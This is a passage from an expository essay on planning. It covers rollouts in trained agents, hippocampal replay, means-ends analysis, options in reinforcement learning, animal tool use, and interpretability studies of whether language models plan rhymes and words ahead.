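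After 8 million practice mazes, the networks used about 30% of their turns for rollouts. At that rate, a 20-second maze has room for roughly 19 rollouts and 44 moves, so the networks spent about a ninth of their time on rollouts. They did more rollouts earlier in training, and smaller networks often did more than larger ones. One would expect both patterns if rollouts make up for a policy that isn't yet good enough to act on directly.

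Several tests showed that the rollouts were useful:

- The networks earned less when the researchers forbade rollouts, and also when they kept the number the same but shuffled the timing.
- Forcing a network to run more rollouts before it set off shortened its route, with gains up to at least 15 rollouts. The gain was much smaller when the researchers withheld the results, so the extra processing time wasn't the main reason.
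- A rollout that reached the goal made the network more likely to take the first imagined move, and one that failed made it less likely.

The last test compared successful and failed rollouts that started from the same square and network state. The rollouts pushed the agent's choice in opposite directions depending on the predicted result, which is good evidence that the agent was evaluating them.

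The networks planned more when they were far from the goal and at the start of a route, as people did, but the match was weak. When the researchers led the networks through each person's moves, the probability of a rollout correlated with that person's thinking time at 0.186. Distance to the goal alone had a stronger correlation, at 0.272. Among positions at the same distance, the networks' correlation was only 0.070, which accounts for about half a percent of the remaining variation. So the model offers a reason for people to think longer in some positions than others, but it predicts little about how long a person will pause at any particular one.

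### Replay in the hippocampus

Rat brains produce something that looks like a rollout. Many cells in the hippocampus, a brain region needed for memory and navigation, each fire when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat stands still, these cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through a maze, as if the rat were running it. Researchers call this replay, though the path need not be one the rat has just taken.

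Jensen and colleagues reanalysed John Widloski and David Foster's recordings from three rats. In each session the rats went back and forth between a fixed "home" well of chocolate milk and other wells chosen at random, and the arena's walls changed between sessions. Replays crossed walls less often than expected by chance and passed through the home well more often. When a replay reached home without crossing a wall, the rat's next step matched the first replayed step 62% of the time, compared with 40% for other replays. The difference disappeared before trips to a random well, when the rat didn't know where it had to go.

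A rat that had already decided to go home might replay the route and then take it, without the replay affecting the decision. To get around this, Jensen and colleagues looked at series of three or more replays before the rat moved. If each replay improves the policy that the next one draws on, later replays should reach home more often. They did, though the evidence was clearer for the third replay (p = 0.009) than for the second (p = 0.068). This fits the model, but rats might also stop replaying once they have found a good route. Only an experiment that changes or blocks replays could show that replays guide the choice.

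We also can't tell from the recordings whether rats weigh the time thinking takes against its benefits. The rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway, so replay added little delay. Consistent with this, they didn't stay longer at a well when home was further away.

Free time is a good time to plan, and surprise may determine what an animal plans about. Momennejad and colleagues' brain-scanning study of replay during rest breaks also found more replay in people whose brains had responded more strongly to rewards that were better or worse than expected. Prioritised sweeping, an engineering method, works in the same way. When a reward differs from its prediction, the program first revises the values of the states that lead to it, because those values are the most likely to be wrong.

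### Choosing what to think about

Jensen's networks chose when to imagine, but the policy determined what they imagined. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained networks that could also choose what to consider, with a small penalty each time they considered something. In one task, people and networks picked one of three snacks. Both soon stopped looking at the snack that seemed worst. More information about that snack would probably not have changed the choice, so the value of perfect information about it was low.

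In a harder task, people had 15 seconds to collect as many points as possible on a path through a branching diagram, and could see the points at each state only while looking at it. The network could get the same information from a world model. People and networks both looked mostly at states near the start and preferred to extend the path with the highest total so far. This is close to best-first search, a standard method that always continues from the most promising state. When the network found a reward, it became more likely to choose that state and the one before it. When it found a loss, it became less likely to choose that state, but no less likely to choose the one before it.

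Chen and colleagues forced the network to search forward and to finish planning before it moved, so it learned only which branches to follow and when to stop. Each look in this task also revealed new information, which ordinary thinking doesn't do. They acknowledge this difference but argue that people must still have added up points along paths in their heads to look where they did. In another of their tasks, people had nothing to look up on screen. They had memorised a loop of nine objects and had to work out what they would earn by going around it. The network learned to step through a model of the loop in order 97% of the time.

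People can miss the best plan because they stop searching too early. In 2012, Quentin Huys and colleagues asked people to plan up to eight moves among six states, with two possible moves from each, so an eight-move plan had 2⁸ = 256 possible routes. Some moves brought a large loss, and people tended to stop evaluating a route as soon as they came to one. If one of the two possible first moves brings such a loss, stopping there leaves only 128 routes to consider. But people stopped even when the best route led through the loss to a larger gain. A model in which people stopped looking beyond large losses explained their choices better than a simple dislike of losses did.

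Practice can also make people plan further ahead. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a search model to players' moves and found that its planning depth rose with experience, both in the laboratory and among more than a million users of a phone app. They inferred this depth from the model and could not observe it directly, though the model also predicted response times and eye movements. Practice can replace planning with habit when a lever always leads to the same food, but a board game keeps producing new positions for which players have no stored response. In such a game, practice may make each step of search quicker or more accurate, which would make a longer search worth the time.

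### How much search trained agents need

Engineers face the same tradeoff when they decide how much computation to give an agent before each move. In 2021, Jessica Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind removed or weakened parts of MuZero's search in tasks including Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a small board. Search helped mostly during training, by supplying better moves to learn from and better experience, and added less when the trained agent used it before each move. Shallow search did as well as deep search except in the tasks that demanded the most reasoning, such as Go. Planning alone also helped the agent little in unfamiliar situations.

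A later study by Jinke He and colleagues (2023) found that MuZero's learned model predicts poorly when actions differ from those its policy would take. This limits how much further search can improve the policy, so the model may partly explain why planning helped so little. Leela avoids this problem because it searches with the actual rules of chess, and its search recovers nearly all the winning moves that its network finds and then drops.

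## How subgoals form

The number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of moves. Fifty moves with two choices each give about a quadrillion routes. An agent can avoid searching most of them by aiming for an intermediate state, such as holding the key, and leaving the details of each stretch until it gets there. But first it has to find out which intermediate states are worth aiming for.

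### Working back from what is missing

*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes an early AI program that made its own subgoals. The program used means-ends analysis, a method Anderson sets out in *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993). In this method, an operator is an action whose conditions and effects the problem solver knows.

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick the most important difference. If there is none, stop.
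2. Find an operator that would reduce that difference.
3. If the operator's conditions hold, apply it and go back to step 1.
4. If they don't, make the unmet condition a subgoal and start again from step 1 with that. Once it holds, return to the operator.

At the locked box, the difference between the current state and the goal is that the food is inside. Unlocking the box would remove that difference, but it requires the key, so getting the key becomes the subgoal, which the agent achieves by pulling the string. This is the backward reasoning from ends to means that Hobbes described, with a rule for each step.

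The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the method. Three disks sit on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to peg C, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The most important difference is the largest disk that is out of place.

| Current aim | What is in the way | Move |
|---|---|---|
| large disk to C | medium disk on top of it, with the small disk on top of that | small to C |
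| medium disk to B | nothing | medium to B |
| large disk to C | small disk on C | small to B |
| large disk to C | nothing | large to C |
| medium disk to C | small disk on top of it | small to A |
| medium disk to C | nothing | medium to C |
| small disk to C | nothing | small to C |

In the first row, the medium disk has to go to B because C must stay clear for the large one, so the small disk has to go to C. This puzzle has only 27 possible arrangements, so blind search would also solve it. With ten disks there are 59,049 arrangements and the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves, but the same rule finds it while tracking at most ten aims at once.

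People seem to do something similar. Anderson quotes a person who talked aloud while solving a larger version and noted that disk 4 had to move, but disk 3 was in its way, and disk 1 was in the way of disk 3. In an experiment he ran with a colleague, the time people took to make a move correlated strongly with the number of subgoals they had to set before it. He also thinks the method answers Guthrie's old complaint that Tolman's theory left the rat buried in thought, because it turns knowledge of what leads to what into action in pursuit of a goal.

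Means-ends analysis can go wrong when reducing one difference makes another impossible to remove. In the Sokoban corridor, pushing the near box onto its target is the obvious way to get closer to the goal, but it makes the level unsolvable. The method also needs a list of operators and a way to rank differences. Programmers supplied both, whereas an agent that learns from reward has to get its subgoals some other way.

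### Larger units of action

In reinforcement learning, the standard term for a larger unit of action is an option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which it can start;
- a policy, which picks the actions while it runs;
- a termination condition β(s), the probability that it stops on reaching state s.

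One of their examples is opening a door. The option can start wherever there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it stops when the door is open. If an option runs for k steps and ends in state s′, its value is the expected size of

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

If opening the locked box takes 12 small movements and the robot has four to choose from each time, there are 4¹² possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. If the robot instead chooses among four options that each last four movements (pull the string, pick up the key, unlock the box and sweep the floor), it makes only three choices, so there are 4³ = 64 sequences. The first choice also receives credit after fewer successes. Under the one-step rule for learning values, the first of three options gains value on the third success, while the first of 12 movements gains it on the twelfth.

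The saving depends on having the right options. If the robot considers the four options alongside the four single movements, it has eight choices at each decision and may search longer than before. If it considers only the options, it can't find a plan that needs any other movement. An option is only a unit of action, so a habit can trigger it as easily as a plan can.

Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, combined learned subgoals with a search like MuZero's. Their world model predicts in one step the state and total reward at the end of a subgoal, so the search skips the actions in between. The system beat strong competitors at problems such as planning routes over several days. Its designers built in the search and a fixed number of subgoals, and training determined what each subgoal meant.

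### Doorways, and options that disappear

Early methods for automatically finding subgoals looked for bottlenecks, states that many routes have to pass through. If two rooms of 25 squares each are joined by a single doorway, 1,250 of the 2,450 possible trips between squares in the rooms go through the doorway, counting each direction separately. In 2001 Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto had a program look for states that occur on successful paths but not on unsuccessful ones. A 2002 method, Q-cut, treated the agent's experience as a network and looked for the narrowest place to cut it. The agent then had to learn how to reach each subgoal, which in the worst case can take as much experience as learning the whole task.

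Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, did without this separate stage. Their method learns the options' policies and stopping probabilities from the task's reward alone, and the designer has to choose only the number of options. To decide whether option o should stop in state s, it calculates

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

where Q(s, o) is the value of carrying on with the option and V(s) is the value of choosing afresh. If A is positive, training makes stopping less likely, and if A is negative, more likely. In a world of four connected rooms, the learned options were most likely to stop near doorways, though nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered. When the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, the agent recovered faster than agents that used only single actions.

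Over longer training on Atari games, however, the options tended to shrink. This probably follows from the formula. If the agent always picks the best option when it chooses afresh, V(s) equals the highest Q available, so A is never positive. Training can then make an option more likely to stop, but never more likely to continue. The reward doesn't prevent this, because the agent can get the most reward possible using single actions. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) also concludes that options trained only for reward will eventually "tend to disappear". The opposite can also happen, with one option taking over the whole task.

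Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinking by adding 0.01 to A. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) gave a reason for such a correction in *When Waiting is not an Option*. They argued that choosing takes time and computation, so an agent should receive a penalty η whenever it switches options. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. This equals η for an option that always stops after one step, and about 0.11η when κ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. An agent with unlimited time to think would not need options. On this view, subgoals are useful because, like habits, they reduce how much an agent has to think.

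The problem has returned in language models that write down a subgoal and decide each turn whether to keep it. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that one such system replaced a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of turns in simulated household tasks and 60% in an online shop. They added small penalties for switching too soon and for keeping a subgoal too long. Early switching fell to 7% and 15% of turns, respectively, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 83.3% to 91.4% on the household tasks and from 61.4% to 69.3% in the shop. Each average comes from only three training runs. In one run of the original system, most of the model's decisions had become unreadable by the end, so steadier subgoals may not account for the whole gain.

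### Subgoals in a network that predicts actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals inside networks that had learned to predict the next actions of goal-directed agents, rather than learning options from reward.

Kobayashi and colleagues used two environments. In the first, a 7 × 7 grid with four walls, an agent had to step on coloured squares in a set order without touching a wrong colour. The subgoals were four fixed pairs of colours, and each of 16 training tasks joined three pairs. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" had to visit coloured places in order by controlling the force at eight joints. They trained a transformer on recordings of expert agents in the grid and a recurrent network on recordings of the ant. The recordings contained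 observations and actions, but no rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels.

The networks learned mainly to predict the next action, but they also learned to predict the next observation, which gave them some direct training on what actions lead to. This second objective had a weight of at most 0.01 in the grid and 10 for the ant. In the grid, some of this training helped, and with very little of it some networks failed to form usable subgoals, though Kobayashi and colleagues suspect this is a quirk of the environment.

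Linear probes predicted the expert's current subgoal from the transformer's activations with about 30% accuracy in the early layers, jumping to about 50% near the middle. Guessing among the four subgoals would give roughly 25%. Much higher accuracy may be impossible, since an agent that has just set off toward red could equally be heading for green. The probe assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as the agent went on.

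To test whether this information could steer behaviour, the researchers froze each network and trained a small controller for each subgoal. The controller is a table of weights U that changes the activations e in one layer:

e ← e + Ue

They then gave the networks longer tasks with subgoals in new orders and switched the controllers on in the right sequence by hand. The new grid task had six pairs of colours, and none of its five transitions from one pair to the next had occurred in the training tasks. The networks solved the new tasks at a high rate when the controllers acted near the middle layer. Later layers still contained readable information about the subgoal, but controllers worked worse there, presumably because the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into individual movements.

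So far, people had supplied the subgoal labels and the order. Kobayashi and colleagues next added a second network, the metacontroller, which had to find the subgoals without labels. At each step t it proposes a new code z̃ₜ for a controller, and a switch βₜ between 0 and 1 determines how far the new code replaces the old one:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

Training adjusted the metacontroller to make the frozen network better at predicting the experts' actions, with a penalty on how much information the codes carried. During training, the metacontroller received the whole recording, including the expert's later actions. It learned to keep βₜ near 0 most of the time and to switch almost exactly when the expert's subgoal changed, though nobody had marked those moments or penalised switching.

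The codes also worked outside the recordings they came from, though far from perfectly. When the researchers inserted a code for one colour partway through an ant's run, the ant reached that colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. For a colour that had never directly followed the previous one in training, inserting the code raised the rate from 10% to 24%.

In the last stage, a new policy learned from reward which codes to use. The agent received a reward of 1 only after completing the whole sequence. If the pretrained networks chose actions one at a time, they would complete it about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no rewards to learn from. The table compares methods over up to a million episodes, with 30 runs per method.

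| What reinforcement learning acted on | Result |
|---|---|
| Single actions of the pretrained network | failed |
| Codes, with the learned switch | high success rate |
| Codes, with a new one at every step | some early successes, but no lasting improvement |
| Codes from a metacontroller trained together with the network | stayed near zero |
| Codes from CompILE, an earlier method for finding subgoals in recordings | stayed near zero |

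Much of the advantage comes from having fewer sequences to search. With four subgoals and six choices, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. If every controller worked perfectly, an agent choosing at random would find the right one about once in 4,000 attempts instead of once in a million. The third row shows that exploring well isn't enough. Holding a code for many steps also means that the credit for a success is divided among fewer choices.

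Learning to predict gave the networks information about the current subgoal and the skill to carry it out. When the researchers trained the metacontroller and the network together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start, so the useful subgoals depended on the earlier training. The metacontroller supplied the switch, the memory for the current code and the pressure to keep codes simple. It also learned from cleaner recordings than the networks needed. Without the metacontroller, the networks repeated sequences like those they had seen and did not explore new combinations of subgoals.

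The experts' behaviour also contained the subgoals from the start, because the researchers had built the tasks out of them. The networks inferred what another agent was aiming for, but they didn't work out for themselves which intermediate states would be useful. The final result doesn't show means-end reasoning either. In each environment the policy learned a single order of colours from reward, much as Skinner's animals learned a chain, though the links were larger. To test for a plan, one could tell the agent that the order had changed and see whether it chose different subgoals before receiving any new reward. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about the size of the advantage because the tasks were so controlled.

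### Where people put their subgoals

People can divide up a task without recordings of an expert. In 2014 Alec Solway and colleagues proposed that the best division is the one that makes good solutions to a range of tasks simplest to describe. In one of their experiments, people learned their way around a small network of places made up of two clusters joined by a narrow link, and then chose where to put a bus stop. Most chose a place at the link, as the theory predicts. This shows that people notice bottlenecks, but not that they aim for them when they plan a trip.

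Carlos Correa and colleagues (2023) proposed instead that people choose subgoals that reduce the search needed for planning while still leading to good routes. They worked out what this predicts for 11,117 networks of eight places, then tested 806 people on 30 of them. Among other tasks, participants said which place they would set as a subgoal on a given trip. Their answers fitted this account better than two rival theories, including Solway's. They fitted even better with the simple rule of choosing the place that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between other places.

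This rule is a version of the bottleneck methods, and Correa and colleagues showed that it often picks subgoals that reduce search. People could follow it without calculating how much search they would save, perhaps by remembering which places they pass through most often. The effort of thinking would then explain why the rule works well, even though using it takes little more than familiarity with those places. Harb and colleagues had to add a penalty for similar effort by hand to stop their options from getting shorter.

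### Animals that join several steps

Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War, described what looks like means-ends analysis in an ape. A chimpanzee named Sultan had a short stick that couldn't reach some fruit outside his cage. A longer stick lay outside, to one side. After trying the short stick on the fruit and tugging at a piece of wire, Sultan paused and looked around. He then used the short stick to pull in the long one, and the long one to get the fruit. Anderson thinks Köhler's reports imply that chimpanzees are capable of means-ends analysis, and believes this capacity is innate in primates.

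Association could explain the episode. Sultan had often raked in fruit with sticks, so long sticks may have become valuable to him, and he may simply have raked one in as he would any valuable object out of reach. Nobody had recorded his full history. In 1945 Herbert Birch found that most of a group of young chimpanzees failed to rake in food with a stick until they had spent three days playing with sticks. Play brought them no food, so ordinary reward can't easily explain the improvement. The improvement is consistent with planning, since a planner also has to learn what sticks can do.

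In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues gave another of Köhler's problems, moving a box under a hanging banana, to pigeons whose history they controlled completely. They taught the birds to push a box toward a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana above it. The birds also learned that jumping at the banana was useless. When the banana hung out of reach and the box stood elsewhere, the birds looked back and forth, then pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Birds that had learned to climb but not to push failed, while those that had learned to push, but not toward a target, pushed the box around aimlessly.

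Association between trained skills is enough to explain the pigeon's behavior. The pigeon pushes the box because it has learned to push toward things, and once the box is under the banana, the scene matches the one in which it learned to climb. Chaining normally can't connect two skills that have never occurred in sequence, but here the first skill happened to produce the cue for the second. In 2014 Robert Cook and Catherine Fowler repeated the result and then offered pigeons two boxes with the same reward history, only one of which they could stand on. The birds pushed both and showed no sign of choosing the one that would help.

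The behavior of New Caledonian crows is harder to explain. Alex Taylor and colleagues (2007) gave seven crows a short stick, some meat in a hole too deep for the stick to reach, and a long stick behind bars. Six first tried to get the long stick with the short one, and four got the meat on their first trial. A learned attraction to long sticks could account for this, as it could for Sultan's behavior. Joanna Wimpenny and colleagues (2009) found that some crows could use up to three tools in sequence. Training on the separate steps helped but wasn't necessary, and the birds weren't just poking at random. Wimpenny's team still found no firm evidence of humanlike planning.

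In 2019 Romana Gruber, Taylor and others hid each stage of such a problem from the others, so crows had to remember where each tool was and avoid a useless tool or apparatus. A fixed attraction to certain tools doesn't explain their success, because the right choice depended on things they couldn't see when they made it. A chain of responses to remembered cues might explain it, as it might in the crow experiment by Boeckle and colleagues, though each extra hidden step makes that explanation more complicated.

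The longest sequence comes from Goffin's cockatoos. Alice Auersperg and colleagues (2013) put a nut in a box with five different locks, each of which blocked the next. A bird had to remove a pin, a screw and a bolt, turn a wheel and slide a latch. One of the ten birds solved the problem without help within five sessions of up to 20 minutes, and five more solved it after watching another bird or being given the locks a few at a time. Once a bird had opened a lock, it rarely failed on that lock again, even though it got no food until it had opened all five.

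Chaining driven by food alone would not explain this steady progress, but cockatoos like to manipulate new objects and may find loosening a part rewarding in itself. The later tests, in which Auersperg and colleagues removed, reordered or disabled locks, are more informative. The birds usually adjusted, for instance by ignoring locks that no longer blocked the way, whereas a bird running through a fixed chain would have started with the pin. However, a bird might also skip ahead because it associates the locks closest to the nut most strongly with food, as in Hull's account of persisting stimuli. Because the birds coped with several kinds of change, it is more likely that they knew something about which lock blocked which, but they may have used that knowledge one lock at a time, without planning the whole sequence.

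## Planning ahead inside a language model

Kobayashi and colleagues' networks learned subgoals by predicting the actions of experts who had them. Language models learn by predicting text, and the people who wrote that text often knew what a sentence would say before they began it. Someone who writes "an" usually has a noun in mind. But a model produces one token at a time, and training scores each prediction separately, so it isn't obvious why anything in the model would prepare for a word several tokens away.

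Part of the answer is that a transformer's attention heads can use activations from every earlier position. A mistake at token 20 therefore changes how the model computes token 20, and also what it computes at tokens 1 to 19 for later use. Let ℓⱼ be the error at position j, and let θᵢ be the model's weights as it uses them at position i. Training then follows the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j > i favour work that the model does now and needs only later.

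### Preparation or a useful trail

A model's activations often contain information about later tokens, and Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help its current prediction but will help a later one. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, it computes only what helps its current prediction, and the same information happens to be useful later. To distinguish the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" networks without the gradient terms that carry the loss at later positions back to computations at earlier ones. A myopic network can still use activations from earlier positions, but training never shapes those activations to help later predictions.

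The first experiment used a task that calls for pre-caching. Each position shows a random number and a switch. The right answer is the number itself if the switch is off, and a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers if it is on. A small network can hardly compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when the switch is on. Ordinary networks learned to do this and had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, while myopic networks had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary networks pre-cached even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines went unused.

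Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch in three ways. Normal training reached an average error of 3.28, myopic training 3.40, and a version that couldn't look back at earlier tokens 5.33. The myopic model thus kept about 94% of the benefit of looking back, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia family, up to 2.8 billion parameters, though those models had already been trained normally beforehand. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, Google's Gemma 2, in which pre-cached features contributed less than others to predicting tokens a few places ahead. It concludes that look-ahead does not come from implicit planning.

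That conclusion equates planning with pre-caching, but a model can do either without the other. If a model is about to write "an accountant", information about "accountant" helps it choose "an". Even myopic training could produce a feature that carries this information, because the feature helps predict the current token. A small myopia gap is therefore weak evidence against planning. The sine task is also weak evidence for planning, because the network prepares numbers without choosing any step to reach a goal.

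### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming verse is a better test of planning because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated its computation with 30 million features, traced which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt, and tested these links by changing the features in the original model.

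Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token, before the second line began, and that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. They had expected the model to wait until the end of the line before choosing a word that rhymed and made sense.

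When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to end on "habit" and wrote a different line leading to that word, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for "green", the model could end on "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same interventions at any other token did not change the ending. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like" in the middle of the line, through features that are active before comparisons.

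Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Some lines kept their opening, as when "Illuminating the peaceful night" became a line about illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. Others changed throughout. In one, a bot "whose responses were never flawed" became one "who tried to be helpful and green".

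The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may not always plan. They also found no sign that the model drafts one line ending in "rabbit" and another ending in "habit" and compares them, so the evidence supports look-ahead to an ending but not search. The influence of "rabbit" on the word "like" could be associative, since lines about rabbits often contain comparisons. Still, the model picks an ending first and then writes words that suit it, which a process working only forward from the previous words would not do.

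### Two conditions, and an accountant

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this finding into a definition of latent planning, meaning planning in a model's activity that it doesn't write out. (Ameisen also worked on the couplet study.) A model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the very next token.
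- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to produce earlier words that suit it.

A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so the example probably fails the second condition.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the simplest case that could pass both. They gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", after one completed example to show the format. The right continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to choose the article first. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the computation runs roughly as follows:

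1. The description activates features for accountants and accounting.
2. These activate features that make the word "accountant" more likely.
3. Both kinds of feature feed into others that favour "an" over "a".
4. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

All five models traced, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, usually got "a" right, but "a" is much more common than "an" in English and in the test. On words that need "an", the two smallest models always chose "a". The 4-billion model did better and the 8-billion model better still, but only the 14-billion model got more than 80% right.

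A second task ruled out the explanation that small models don't know the answer. Given a prompt in which four of five dogs had left, they wrote "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, small models still gave the right number, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models often changed the number to match the verb. Models did worse on a third task, choosing between "el" and "la" in Spanish. No model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few planning features.

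To test whether the features mattered, Hanna and Ameisen switched them off in cases the model had got right and multiplied them by five in cases it had got wrong. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default. Boosting random features didn't help.

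Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a feature for "accountant" might favour "an" just because the two words have similar representations. They froze all the other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features. Another possible objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left". That seems right, though in either case the model looks only one token beyond the next.

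### Little backward planning in couplets

For a longer test, Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines of couplets, written by Qwen-3 32B. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% with an exact rhyme, or about 80% if matching vowels counted. It mostly seemed to improvise. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line break directed attention back to the end of the first line and brought the rhyme sound forward. The sound affected the choice of word only after this step.

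They then suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the first condition held, at least partly. To test the second condition, they removed the last word from both the original line and the new one, then had the model complete each while still steering it toward the new rhyme. If the model had planned the new line around the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing the new line than the original, but the choice of line made almost no difference.

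The models showed hints of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", became active shortly before the word appeared, often early enough to set up a phrase like "in the night". Strengthening such features in ordinary stories sometimes led the model to write the whole phrase, and this happened more often in larger models.

### Do other models do the same?

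Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They didn't use features. For two rhyme groups, such as words like "pain" and words like "sick", they averaged the activations x at the end of 85 first lines from each group and added the difference to a single token:

x ← x + 1.5(x̄₂ − x̄₁)

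Applying this intervention to the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymes. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. For example, a line that began "Soaring above" and ended in "sing" now ended "bathed in a golden light".

To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the last word of each second line and had the models complete it without seeing the first line. All the models chose a word from the original rhyme group more often than chance, so the rest of the line contained information about the rhyme. Lines written under the intervention gave similar results. In a related experiment with questions, pushing the model toward an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" changed the article from "an" to "a".

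Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried the feature method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, suppressing features for the natural rhyme and injecting "around" raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only at the last token of the prompt. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the "planning site" in Claude, but acknowledged in a July 2026 revision that the site is different and that interventions at the newline have no effect in these models. The result is hardly evidence of planning ahead, because the last token comes immediately before the rhyme word and the model has no chance to adapt the rest of the line to the rhyme.

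| Study | Models | Where the push worked | Did earlier words lead to the new ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | newline | yes, in the examples shown |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | end of first line | hardly |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | last word of first line; newline in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | yes, more than chance |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | just before the rhyme word | no earlier words left to write |

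In the first three studies, information at the end of the first line helped determine a rhyme many tokens later, but the findings differ on how much it shapes the words between. Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets even at 14 billion parameters. Both teams tested Qwen-3 models.

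Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues required only a rate above chance, and a line can pass if its last few words set up the rhyme, as "bathed in a golden" does for "light". Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme while it completed the line, which may have hidden a small contribution from the wording. The mechanisms also look similar. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line accounted for 59% to 93% of the intervention's effect in four couplets, and they mattered mostly near the end of the second line. These open models seem to carry a rhyme sound forward and prepare the last phrase, but rarely write a whole line toward one chosen word. Claude 3.5 Haiku may do more, but outside researchers can't run the same experiments on it.

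The negative results also depend on the method. Jacopin tried six other ways of changing the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and all failed. One used average differences, much like the method of Maar and colleagues, but Jacopin applied it just before the rhyme word, while Maar and colleagues applied theirs to the last word of the first line.

### Reading the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to read much longer stretches of future text from a model's activations. In *Parascopes*, they took activations from Llama 3.2 3B at the break between two paragraphs. In one method, they copied the activations into the same model with an otherwise empty prompt and had it generate text. In another, they trained a linear map to turn the activations into a summary vector, which a separate program decoded into text.

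Each score measures how similar the generated text was to the paragraph the model actually wrote. The two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55. Text generated from an empty prompt scored 0.20, rising to 0.50 when the model was given the first five tokens of the real paragraph and 0.82 when it was given the full context. So a single position contains rough information about what comes next, about as much as the paragraph's first five tokens provide.

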